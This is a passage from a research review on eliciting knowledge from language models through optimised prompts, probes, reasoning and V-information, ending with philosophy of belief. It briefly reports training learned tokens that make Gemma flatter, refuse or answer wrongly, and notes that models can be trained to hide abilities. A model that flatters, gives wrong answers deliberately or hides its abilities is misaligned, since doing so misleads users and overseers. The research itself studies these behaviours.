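The prompts so far have been ordinary questions, but researchers can also optimise an input to stand for a concept. "Concept" means different things in different papers. *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses it to mean a task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Like the Bayesian account of prompting, the paper's theory treats the examples in a prompt as evidence about the task.

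They add ten new tokens per task to GPT-2 Large and train only the vectors for those tokens, as in prompt tuning. They then run the model on 100 candidate examples and measure how strongly each one predicts the new tokens. The four best examples become the prompt, and the learned tokens are no longer needed. On eight classification datasets and eight GPT models, these examples improved accuracy by an average of 12.5% relative to randomly chosen ones. The gain disappeared when they replaced the learned tokens with random existing ones.

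The control shows that the learned tokens contained useful information about the task. This information was not just a quirk of GPT-2's vectors, because the examples selected with them transferred as plain text to other models, such as GPT-3, that couldn't use the vectors themselves. But the tokens were trained using the correct labels, so the method doesn't show that GPT-2 had represented the task in the same way beforehand.

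In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a single new word to represent a way of answering, such as being very brief or flattering the user. They added requests such as "Give me a {new word} answer" to 700 questions and paired them with responses from a stronger model that all had the chosen property. Training changed only the new word's vector. They then tested Gemma-3-4B-IT on 100 other questions.

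They also asked Gemma what the new word meant, then replaced the word with Gemma's description or a synonym it suggested. The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers each version closed. A score above 100% means the answers had more of the property than the training answers did.

| Property of the answers | New word | Gemma's description | Best synonym |
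|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemma's descriptions are better evidence than the new words about whether it already had a concept. A trained vector can carry a lot of information, so a new word might work even if Gemma lacked the concept. An ordinary description contains no trained vectors. If it makes Gemma flatter people just as much as the new word does, Gemma could already flatter on request, and the new word probably elicited that behaviour. The new word for frequent use of "like" reproduced the habit fully but the description didn't, so the vector had captured something that Gemma's description left out.

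One of Gemma's synonyms for the word that produced one-sentence answers was unexpected: "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a "machine-only synonym", because people wouldn't take "lack" to mean "brief".

Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym and also behaved as if it were one, so the two ways of asking gave the same answer, although people would disagree with it. A study that only measured similarity to human concepts would count this as an error, but it may be a real feature of how these models use the word. The two methods did not usually agree, however, and the first synonym Gemma listed closed only 25% of the gap on average.

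### Prompts that activate a feature

Another approach skips the answers and searches for a prompt that strongly activates some part of the model, such as a neuron. People who study image models have long done this by adjusting a picture until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. With text, a search for activation alone tends to end in gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, extended GCG to look for prompts that are both fluent and effective. The trade-off has the form

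$$\max_p\; a(p)-\lambda\,H(p)$$

where $a(p)$ is the activation, $H(p)$ is how improbable the model finds the prompt, and λ sets how much fluency matters. With λ at zero, only activation counts. Thompson and colleagues keep a range of prompts along this trade-off, so a reader can see whether the theme of the fluent ones survives in the stronger but stranger ones. The method also works for directions in the activations, which need not belong to a single neuron.

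Searching for prompts that activate a neuron shows only what can activate it. Even if the search finds sentences about snakes, the neuron may not be the model's concept of a snake. It may respond just as strongly to ropes, and the model may not use it when answering questions about snakes. Thompson and colleagues compare their prompts with the dataset passages that most activate the same feature, which helps because each method can miss text that the other finds.

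The feature itself may also be unreliable. Shani (2026), in *From Found to Designed*, points out that only a fraction of the features that sparse autoencoders find reappear when researchers repeat the training from another random start. She argues that the field still lacks criteria for distinguishing concepts that a model encodes from features that merely correlate with the tool used to find them. An optimised prompt can't solve this problem, because a search will also find inputs that strongly activate a meaningless direction. A similar search on random directions would show how convincing such prompts look by chance.

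### How context rearranges familiar words

A prompt can also create a new arrangement of concepts. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated everyday words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a grid. They took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list as its prompt, which did not mention the grid. The model had to predict any neighbour of the last word.

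With a short list, the activations for the words showed no sign of the grid. As the list grew, they changed fairly suddenly until a two-dimensional plot of them looked like the grid. The researchers also arranged words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The activations for the two fruits were still close together in an early layer but nearly opposite each other by layer 26. In the later layers, the relation in the prompt had largely replaced the ordinary one between the fruits.

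To measure this without relying on pictures, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

$$E=\sum_{(i,j)\,\text{neighbours}}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Suppose the prompt defines the chain apple–car–bird–water, and the words start at positions 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a line. The squared distances between neighbours are 4, 1 and 4, so E is 9. If the model moves the words to positions 1, 2, 3 and 4, E falls to 3. E would be zero if all the words had the same position, but the pictures and the model's accuracy rule that out. In the experiments, E reached its minimum shortly before the model became good at predicting neighbours.

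The model could have found neighbours by copying them from earlier in the list. On a grid of 25 words, the chance that a given word has already appeared after 50 steps is roughly

$$1-\left(\tfrac{24}{25}\right)^{50}\approx 0.87$$

so copying would give high accuracy quite early. Llama's accuracy followed a different curve, with a slow phase and then a fast one. This makes simple copying an unlikely explanation, though a more complicated kind of copying might fit better.

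Words that already had a strong order were harder to rearrange. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual weekly cycle remained the most prominent pattern in the activations, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth dimensions. Even so, with enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order. Elicited and induced structure can therefore coexist in the same activations, and the less prominent one can determine the answer.

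A long optimised prompt full of examples might also induce a new structure. If such a prompt makes a model's similarity judgements match human ones, the human pattern may come from the examples, and finding that pattern in the activations wouldn't show that it was there before the prompt. However, an induced structure may be less useful to the model than one it already had. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeats the grid task, then adds an instruction that requires the model to use the new relations. Models that had encoded the grid still struggled to apply it. Testing for transfer to another task may therefore help to distinguish induced structure from structure that was already there.

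### A test with a shuffled target

A clean experiment would combine parts of these studies. Researchers could divide the 128 THINGS objects into two sets of 64 and optimise a prompt on triplets from the first set until the model's choices matched human ones. They would then freeze the prompt and use it for pairwise ratings and feature questions on both sets, changing only the answer-format instructions.

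Next they would repeat the search with the same budget but a shuffled target. Each object in the first set would take another object's place in the human map, so that "lion" might get the neighbours of "banjo". The target would still be a consistent map with the same clusters, but its clusters would be attached to the wrong words. Shuffling each triplet answer separately would be a worse control, because the answers would contradict each other and no map could fit them.

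| Result of the search | Other tasks, same objects | Other tasks, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt elicits a shared structure | Improves | Improves |
| The prompt stores answers to triplets | Little change | Little change |
| The prompt induces a map of the 64 objects | May improve | Little change |
| Shuffled target | Shows how far an induced map spreads | Little change expected |

The comparison on the original objects works like selectivity for probes. If the model learns the shuffled map as easily as the human one and applies it to ratings and features, agreement between tasks is no evidence that the structure came from the model. Testing on the new objects then matters more, because the shuffled map contains no information about them.

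The type of prompt affects what the control can show. There are 64! ways to assign 64 objects to 64 places, so specifying one takes

$$\log_2(64!)\approx 296\ \text{bits}$$

AutoPrompt's five tokens hold at most 74 bits, too few to store the whole arrangement. A single soft vector might be able to store it, judging by the capacities that Kuratov and colleagues measured, and a readable prompt of several hundred words certainly could. A short hard prompt may therefore fail on the shuffled target only because it is too short to store the arrangement, and its success on the human target could still come from a simple rule.

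Such a rule might be "treat living things as alike", which is short enough to fit in a prompt and would improve the match with people on new objects and in every task. The prompt would elicit the model's knowledge of which objects are living, but the decision to group by it would come from the prompt. To check for this, the researchers could optimise more prompts for another sensible target, such as grouping objects by size or colour. If those transfer just as well, the model knows many facts about the objects and can organise them on request, and there is no special reason to think it uses the human-like grouping by default.

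The default structure would have to come from unoptimised prompts. The researchers could ask for triplets, ratings and features in several neutral wordings, repeat each to measure its reliability, and see which groupings appear in all of them. If an optimised prompt made this common structure clearer without changing its main groups, there would be good reason to think the prompt had elicited it.

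No published study appears to do all of this. Suresh and colleagues compared tasks but didn't optimise prompts, while Hewitt and colleagues optimised inputs for ways of answering rather than for relations among objects. The experiment would not be especially demanding, since Studdiford and colleagues have already collected about 2.7 million triplet answers from open models. Most of the extra work would be the prompt searches, which have to run several times for each target because a single search may succeed or fail by luck.

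## What can a model encode that prompts fail to extract?

When a prompt search fails to retrieve a fact from a model, the model may lack the fact or may encode it in a form that the prompts can't extract. Standard information theory doesn't help much here, because it measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a signal. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with intercepted, encrypted messages. The messages contain the enemy's plans, since enough computation would decrypt them, but they are almost useless to anyone who can't break the code.

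### Information that a reader can use

Their alternative, V-information, counts only what a stated set of readers can use. Let 𝒱 be that set, for example all linear probes. Each reader f turns a signal X, such as the activations for a name, into probabilities for Y, such as a birthplace:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

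$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the average number of bits the best reader in the set needs to specify the birthplace when given the activations. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the number it needs without them, and the usable information is the second quantity minus the first. If 𝒱 contains every possible reader, the usable information equals the ordinary mutual information between X and Y.

Suppose two activations, a and b, are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. They differ for a person born in Florence and match for a person born in Rome. Let c be 1 only when a and b are both 1.

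| a | b | Birthplace | a + b − 2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Rome | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | Florence | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Florence | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Rome | 0 |

A probe that can check whether a and b match gets every birthplace right, so the activations carry one bit of information about birthplace. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of a and b. For any weights, its scores for the two Florence rows have the same total as its scores for the two Rome rows. On average, it therefore can't do better than giving each city a probability of one half, so the usable information for linear probes is zero.

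If a later layer computes c, a linear probe can recover the full bit from a + b − 2c. That layer makes the existing information about the person usable by the probe without adding any.

A prompt can also count as a reader. With the weights fixed, each prompt turns a question into probabilities for the answers, and extractable knowledge is roughly what prompts of a stated type and length can use. The fit isn't exact, because the theory requires that for any prediction a reader makes for one person, some available reader makes the same prediction for everyone. AutoPrompt's "bishop" prompt made such a blanket prediction, but there may be no such prompt for other answers.

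Adding readers to a set never increases the number of bits that its best reader needs. But linear probes and prompts are different sets of readers, and neither set contains the other, so a probe's score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what prompts can extract. A more powerful probe would find the pattern in the table, but with limited data it could also fit patterns that aren't real. The bound that Xu and colleagues prove on the estimation error grows with the complexity of the set of readers.

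### Ranking answers with a probe

In *Inside-Out*, a probe ranked some correct answers first that the model never generated. The study defines knowledge in a way that allows a direct comparison between probes and outputs. For a question q and a scoring method S, the degree of knowledge is the share of answer pairs that S puts in the right order:

$$K_q(S)=\frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of all pairs }(a,\tilde a)}$$

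Here a is a correct answer and ã is an incorrect one. A model has hidden knowledge under this definition if some method that uses its activations gets a clearly higher average K than every method that uses only its output probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B with three output-based scores. Two were based on the probability of generating the answer, one with a correction for its length and one without. For the third, P(True), they gave the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "correct". The probe used the model's activations for the question and answer together.

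The table gives Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called B58.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
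| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs, and only the probe scores the correct answer higher in all of them. But it gives "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465, so a perfect K doesn't require much confidence in a correct answer.

The probe had a higher average K than every output-based score for all three models and all four relations. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The difference was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

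A better ranking didn't necessarily produce many more right answers. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among Gemma's 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 22.7% to 23.7%, despite Gemma's large gap in K. Across the three models, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. It reached 32.0% when they added the correct answer to the lists that lacked one. Most of the potential gain therefore came from correct answers the models had not generated.

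The share of questions whose correct answer is ranked first but never generated also depends on the criterion. It is 9% in the main comparison, but 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also never generated any other correct form of the answer and gave the official one a probability below 1%.

### Was the comparison fair to prompts?

A probe shows hidden knowledge by this definition only if it beats every output-based score, including P(True) with the best possible prompt. Gekhman and colleagues tried three scores without optimising their prompts, and they acknowledge that a carefully written instruction might do significantly better. The P(True) results give some reason to expect this, because P(True) beat the other output-based scores in every setting and is the reason Llama's gap is small. Asking Llama to check an answer instead of producing one revealed more of what it encoded,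 although checking is easier because the prompt contains the answer.

The probe also had training that the prompts lacked. It learned from 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and none of them covered the test facts. A fairer comparison would use a prompt for P(True) optimised on the same 4,000 labelled answers. If that prompt matched the probe on the test questions, the knowledge would be extractable. If the probe still outperformed prompts from several kinds of optimiser, the case for hidden knowledge would be much stronger, though not conclusive, because finding the best prompt is NP-hard and the optimisers could all have missed it.

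Some of the probe's success may come from patterns in its training data. For example, it could favour record labels that are often correct, much as OptiPrompt favoured common answers. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing relations with many possible answers, and the risk hardly applies to spouses. The correct answers they added came from a database, while the incorrect ones came from the model, so the form of a name might also reveal that some of the added answers are correct. Training a classifier on only the text of the question and answer would show how much of the probe's success these patterns could explain.

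The 9% figure is also harder to dismiss because every correct answer in the probe's training data was the model's own first choice. If the probe had only learned to favour answers to which the model assigns high probability, it would have ranked the correct answers that the model never generated low.

"Never generated" also applies only to one wording. If the model gives an answer with probability P, the chance of missing it in k attempts is

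$$(1-P)^k$$

If an answer has a 0.3% probability of appearing on each attempt, the chance that it never appears in 1,000 attempts is about 5%. The probability of an answer that never appears is therefore probably below 0.3% with that prompt, but another prompt could raise it. *Inside-Out* is good evidence that activations contain information that three simple output scores don't reveal, but much weaker evidence about what the best prompt could extract.

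### Correct answers among the likely tokens

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its output contains more information than the answer it gives. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, describe a model that names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving the right answer, Olympia, a high probability. On general-knowledge questions from DBpedia, they found that the correct answer matched Llama-3-8B's most likely token 17.2% of the time and at least one of its five most likely tokens 57.9% of the time.

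These figures probably overstate the model's knowledge. Tao and colleagues counted a token as a match if it shared any three consecutive characters with the answer, so "general" would match "Argentina". A list of five likely tokens can also contain Olympia just because it is a well-known city in Washington. Some results are odd for a measure of knowledge. For example, with the 100 most likely tokens, the smaller Llama-3 model matched 67.8% of the answers about the most popular books, and the much larger one only 44.2%.

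A second experiment by Tao and colleagues is more convincing. The original prompts had allowed the models to answer "unsure", and this experiment blocked that response. On the most popular DBpedia topics, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B, but only from 16.0% to 18.3% for Llama-2-70B. The models now stated the additional correct answers, so the original prompt had suppressed at least some information that they could express. Some of these answers must be lucky guesses, however, because a model that has to answer will sometimes be right by chance.

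### A signal lost at the threshold

A model's output can carry the right information even if the model gives the same answer to every question. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 proposed conclusions to logic problems followed from the premises. Half of the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

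They then examined the margin, which is the model's score for "YES" minus its score for "NO". The model answers "YES" whenever the margin is positive. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 6 and 5, and two invalid ones have margins of 4 and 3. The model accepts all four. Subtracting 4.5 from each margin leaves only the valid conclusions positive, without changing the order of the four. On the real data, a single correction of this kind, fitted on other logic problems, raised accuracy to 81.0%.

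The table compares three sizes of Qwen3. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the corrected margin | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

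The probe was always slightly better than the margin, but its advantage shrank from about 0.08 to about 0.01 as the models grew. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what looks like hidden knowledge in this setting is already in the output. The largest model did worse than the middle one because 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

A prompt with four worked examples had almost the same effect as the correction. It centred the smallest model's margins on zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the order of the margins stayed largely the same. The examples seem to have supplied a better threshold and elicited a ranking that the model could already compute. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy further to 90.2%, which a new threshold alone would not achieve.

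Some prompts can reverse the signal. When the researchers asked the 4B model to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, its AUC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. An AUC of 0.03 is as informative as one of 0.97, because the model ranks nearly every pair the wrong way round. The output contained the information, but with the labels reversed. Moving the threshold could not correct this, and accuracy afterwards was only about 50%.

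A threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, though, because K depends only on the order of the answers to one question, and subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change that order. The relevant comparison is between the rankings themselves, where the probe had a large advantage on facts and a small one on logic. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a formal version of this comparison, which measures the usable information that one signal gives a reader beyond what another provides. Here, that would mean treating the output as a baseline and counting only what the activations add.

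Recalling a fact may well differ from checking an argument, and Villuri and colleagues tested only synthetic problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also raise a concern about probes. When the models wrote their own conclusions, a classifier given only ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. Those models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. The short names in *Inside-Out* have fewer visible clues, so this concern probably applies less there.

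### Probes that detect hard questions

A probe may also predict whether a model will be right without using any information about the answer. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict correctness from the question alone. They compared probes on the model's own activations with probes on the activations of another model given the same question. If a probe detects only how hard the question is, the other model's activations should work just as well.

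On the full sets of factual questions, they did for two of the three models. But about 80% of the time, the models either both answered correctly or both failed, so a probe could use one model's likely success to predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where the models differed. On these, a model's own activations gave better predictions for every factual dataset, by about 5%, but no consistent advantage in mathematics.

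The 5% suggests that activations contain something specific to what each model can recall, but this explains only a small part of such probes' success. *Inside-Out* avoids this problem because its probe ranks different answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty is the same for all of them.

### Facts that surface only in the right context

A model may be able to express some information only when it follows certain text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could complete a memorised biography but rarely answer a question that gave only the person's name, because the question lacked the cue they needed. Training the models on reworded versions of each biography fixed this, but a prompt can only use links that are already in the weights.

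Calderon and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in frontier models when they compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. The table shows the results for Gemini-3-Pro. Both recall figures are shares of the facts the model had encoded.

| | Least-visited pages | Most-visited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly | 63.3% | 84.6% |
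| Recalled with reasoning | 83% | 96% |

The model had encoded nearly all the obscure facts by this measure, but it often failed to recall them. The measure may somewhat overstate what the model has encoded, because the test supplies the passage of about 100 words before the answer, and a strong model might infer the answer from it. The researchers screened out completions that were easy to guess, and Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed the test for 85% of the facts, so a weak model can rarely infer the answer from the passage. Repeating the test on pages written after a model's training would show how much a strong model can infer.

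Larger Gemma 3 models encoded more facts but still could not recall many of them directly. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, but the share that were encoded and could not be recalled directly reached as much as 40%.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when a question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when it reversed that order. V-information allows for this, since it can be easy to compute Y from X and hard to compute X from Y. The models could often pick out an answer that they had failed to produce. When they chose from several possible answers, reversed questions were easier for nine of the 13 models and at most slightly harder for the other four.

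Rewording a question made much less difference. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the source text with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. The tests compared overall scores, so a rewording could have corrected some answers, as it did for BERT in the DirectX example, and broken about as many others. Calderon and colleagues also didn't search for the best wording. Still, the result suggests that simple paraphrasing is unlikely to produce large overall gains in these models, and that adding context is more promising.

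### Recall through reasoning

Reasoning lets a model write its own context before it answers. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) took three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question in both modes. Most of the questions asked for a single fact and needed no intermediate steps. Reasoning consistently increased the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and the gap often widened with more samples. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, the share nearly doubled in some comparisons. The same weights could therefore produce many correct answers that did not appear in the samples without reasoning.

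The researchers then replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the extra length mattered. The filler contains no information about any answer, so the improvement is unusually clean evidence of elicitation. Accuracy eventually fell as the filler got longer, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

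The rest of the gain seems to come from related facts that the model recalls while reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues extracted those facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and put the list into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning, using only facts that came from the model. However, some clues to the answer may have survived the filtering. When the model recalled false facts, its final answer was also more likely to be false.

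These lists were different for every question, whereas prompt optimisation usually looks for one prompt that works for all of them. A fact about Dante's exile may help a model recall his birthplace but won't help it recall John Donne's. A single optimised prompt may therefore fail on a fact that the model could recall with the right context. An optimiser could avoid this problem by finding a general instruction, such as to list related facts before answering. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't do their best reasoning for recall by default, so such an instruction might help.

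Reasoning could also produce correct answers by inference or guessing, but Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that this probably doesn't explain most of the gain. In models optimised for reasoning, reasoning recovered only 5–20% of the facts that the model had not encoded, compared with the 40–65% mentioned earlier for encoded ones. Even with reasoning, frontier models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts. These facts are better candidates for knowledge that prompts can't extract, but Calderon and colleagues tried only a few questions about each one, and the passages in the encoding test had already extracted most of these facts.

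### Recognising a flawed problem without saying so

Researchers can train a model to hide an ability, but even without such training, a model might encode information that its answers don't reflect. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) tests for this with two probes, one for the correct option and one for the option the model chooses. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, apply the idea to mathematics problems that are unsolvable because information is missing or contradictory. Models often invent solutions to such problems.

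They trained one linear probe to predict whether a problem was really solvable, which they call knowledge, and another to predict whether the model's response treated it as solvable, which they call verbalisation. Across seven models, the AUC was 0.66 to 0.87 for knowledge and 0.83 to 0.94 for verbalisation. The probes used related but different directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity of 0.26 to 0.65 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles).

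The researchers then warned the models that a problem might be unsolvable. The models declined unsolvable problems more often, with few false alarms on solvable ones. For Gemma 4 31B, the warning changed the verbalisation probe's prediction alone in 34.6% of cases and the knowledge probe's alone in 6.6%. A stronger hint raised these figures to 55.2% and 8.4%. The other models showed a similar pattern, except that Llama-3.1-8B showed almost no difference with the milder warning. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the prompts mainly changed what the models said about a problem and had less effect on their internal assessment of it.

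If so, the warning elicited a judgement that the models had often already made. But the verbalisation probe read activations from 20 points across the written response, so it may partly have detected that the text had already called the problem unsolvable. A prompt that changes the text would then change this probe's prediction almost automatically. The knowledge probe is also a rough measure, because its labels record whether the problem was solvable, not what the model had worked out. Reading both probes just before the response begins would be a better test.

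Xiros and colleagues also pushed the activations along the probes' directions and report that this could make models decline unsolvable problems more often. This is better evidence than the probes' accuracy alone that the directions affect behaviour. But it doesn't show that prompts couldn't extract the information, because a plain warning had already extracted much of it.

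## When does the evidence justify saying that a model knows something?

Suppose a model answers "Rome" whenever it is asked plainly where Dante was born, but "Florence" when given a prompt optimised on other people's birthplaces. Two researchers could agree on every measurement of this model and still disagree about whether it knows Dante's birthplace, because they mean different things by "know". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the wider dispute about language models' abilities to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition.

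"Explicit knowledge" has at least three meanings. For Hongler and colleagues, a model has it if sampling gives the right answer with sufficiently high probability, so Dante's birthplace could qualify once someone has found a prompt that reliably produces "Florence". Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses the term for rules and facts that a system stores in a readable form, as a database does, and holds that neural networks have no such knowledge. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, use it for records outside the model that people can read, cite and correct. They count a model's confident prediction as a judgement that may be wrong, so "Florence" would not qualify however reliably the prompt produced it.

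### Beliefs and dispositions to believe

People believe many things that they aren't thinking about, and philosophers call these dispositional beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view that a belief is a representation stored in memory and recalled when needed. In "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" (1994), Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe, which are readiness to form beliefs that someone doesn't yet have. Someone may believe that Dante was born in Florence and that Florence is north of Rome, without having concluded that Dante was born north of Rome. If asked, they would agree at once, but they would form that belief only then.

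Palermos (2018), in *Epistemic presentism*, explains that dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe both rely on what is already in the person's mind. The person retrieves a dispositional belief from memory, whereas a disposition to believe requires a further step, such as an inference. Both can produce an answer almost immediately, so speed doesn't distinguish them.

Prompts can produce the same output, "Florence", in ways that justify different conclusions about the model. If the prompt activates a stored link between Dante and Florence, the model has something like a dispositional belief. If the model works out the answer from other stored facts, such as Dante's exile from Florence, it has something like a disposition to believe. If the prompt pushes the model towards Florence for any Italian name, the model has neither, because part of what produced the answer came from outside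 it.

Palermos raises the radical objection that dispositional beliefs don't exist. He starts from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's thought experiment, in which Inga remembers a museum's address, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, keeps it in a notebook. If Inga has a belief about the address before she recalls it, and Otto's notebook does the same job as her memory, then Otto has that belief before he looks the address up. By the same reasoning, people would have beliefs about every number in their phone's directory, which seems absurd. Palermos concludes that neither Inga nor Otto has a belief about the address until it comes to mind, and that memory contains only dispositions to believe.

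One reply is that human memory differs from a notebook in its details. For example, people remember connections better when they make them themselves. Palermos answers that a standard based on such details would deny beliefs to any creature whose memory worked differently from ours. Such a standard would presumably exclude language models too, whatever the experiments showed.

Audi considered whether his distinction was "largely artificial" for explaining actions, but remained sceptical about dropping it. Palermos also keeps part of it, since he accepts that retrieving something differs from inferring it. This is the difference that matters for prompt optimisation, and researchers can study it without deciding whether to call either state a belief.

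Another view identifies belief with a cluster of dispositions to speak, act and react in certain ways. A model that says "Florence" with one prompt and "Rome" with all the others would have only some of the relevant dispositions, so it would be an in-between case. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) rejects this view and argues that beliefs are stored representations, which it says can have diverse formats. Calling the model an in-between case describes its behaviour well, but leaves open whether "Florence" came from the weights or the prompt.

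### Tacit knowledge

Budding proposes tacit knowledge as a standard that depends on where the answer comes from. It lies between explicit knowledge and mere conformity, where a system's behaviour only has to fit a rule. A network that tells cats from dogs might conform to the rule that pointed ears mean a cat. If every cat in the test also has slit pupils, the network conforms equally well to a rule about pupils. Tacit knowledge requires an internal structure that causes the answers and so explains them.

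The account comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who set three conditions in 1990:

1. The inputs and outputs have meanings, as text does.
2. Answers that depend on the same fact come from a common internal mechanism. Davies calls this causal systematicity.
3. Inputs about the same thing share a property that sends them to that mechanism.

A network that had memorised "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to Paris" as two unrelated sentences would meet the first condition but not the second.

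The philosopher W. V. Quine objected to an earlier theory of tacit knowledge because many sets of rules can fit the same behaviour, so it is unclear how anyone could tell which set guides it. Budding answers that experimenters can tell by intervening on the model. Changing a mechanism shared by all the model's answers about the Eiffel Tower should change every one of them, while changing one memorised sentence should affect only that sentence.

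Davies thought neural networks with distributed representations fail the third condition. The activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs need not share any property that engages the same mechanism. Budding considers this condition too strict, because language models represent similar inputs with similar vectors, and similarity may be enough to engage the same mechanism.

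This reply is plausible for ordinary paraphrases but weaker for optimised prompts. An optimised prompt can look like nonsense and need not be close to the plain question, and Melamed and colleagues found that the two kinds of prompt can produce quite different activations in a model's middle layers. Evidence that a model uses one mechanism for many plain questions about Dante therefore wouldn't show that it uses the same mechanism for an optimised prompt.

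Budding's main evidence that language models have tacit knowledge is a 2022 study in which Meng and colleagues edited single facts in a model's weights. After they changed the Eiffel Tower's location to Berlin, the model wrote that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. The edits usually also changed the model's answers to paraphrased prompts and left most unrelated facts unchanged, as one would expect if the answers had a common cause. However, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that editing other parts of the network worked about as well as editing the part where Meng and colleagues had located the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the original fact was stored, and Budding calls the case for tacit knowledge preliminary.

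One could try such an edit on the Dante example by changing his birthplace to Venice and then running the optimised prompt. If the model still output "Florence", the prompt would probably be supplying the city or using a route that the edit had missed. If it output "Venice", the edit might have reached the link that the prompt relies on, or it might be strong enough to override the prompt. Disturbing the existing link, as in the earlier causal test, would be easier to interpret because it adds no new city.

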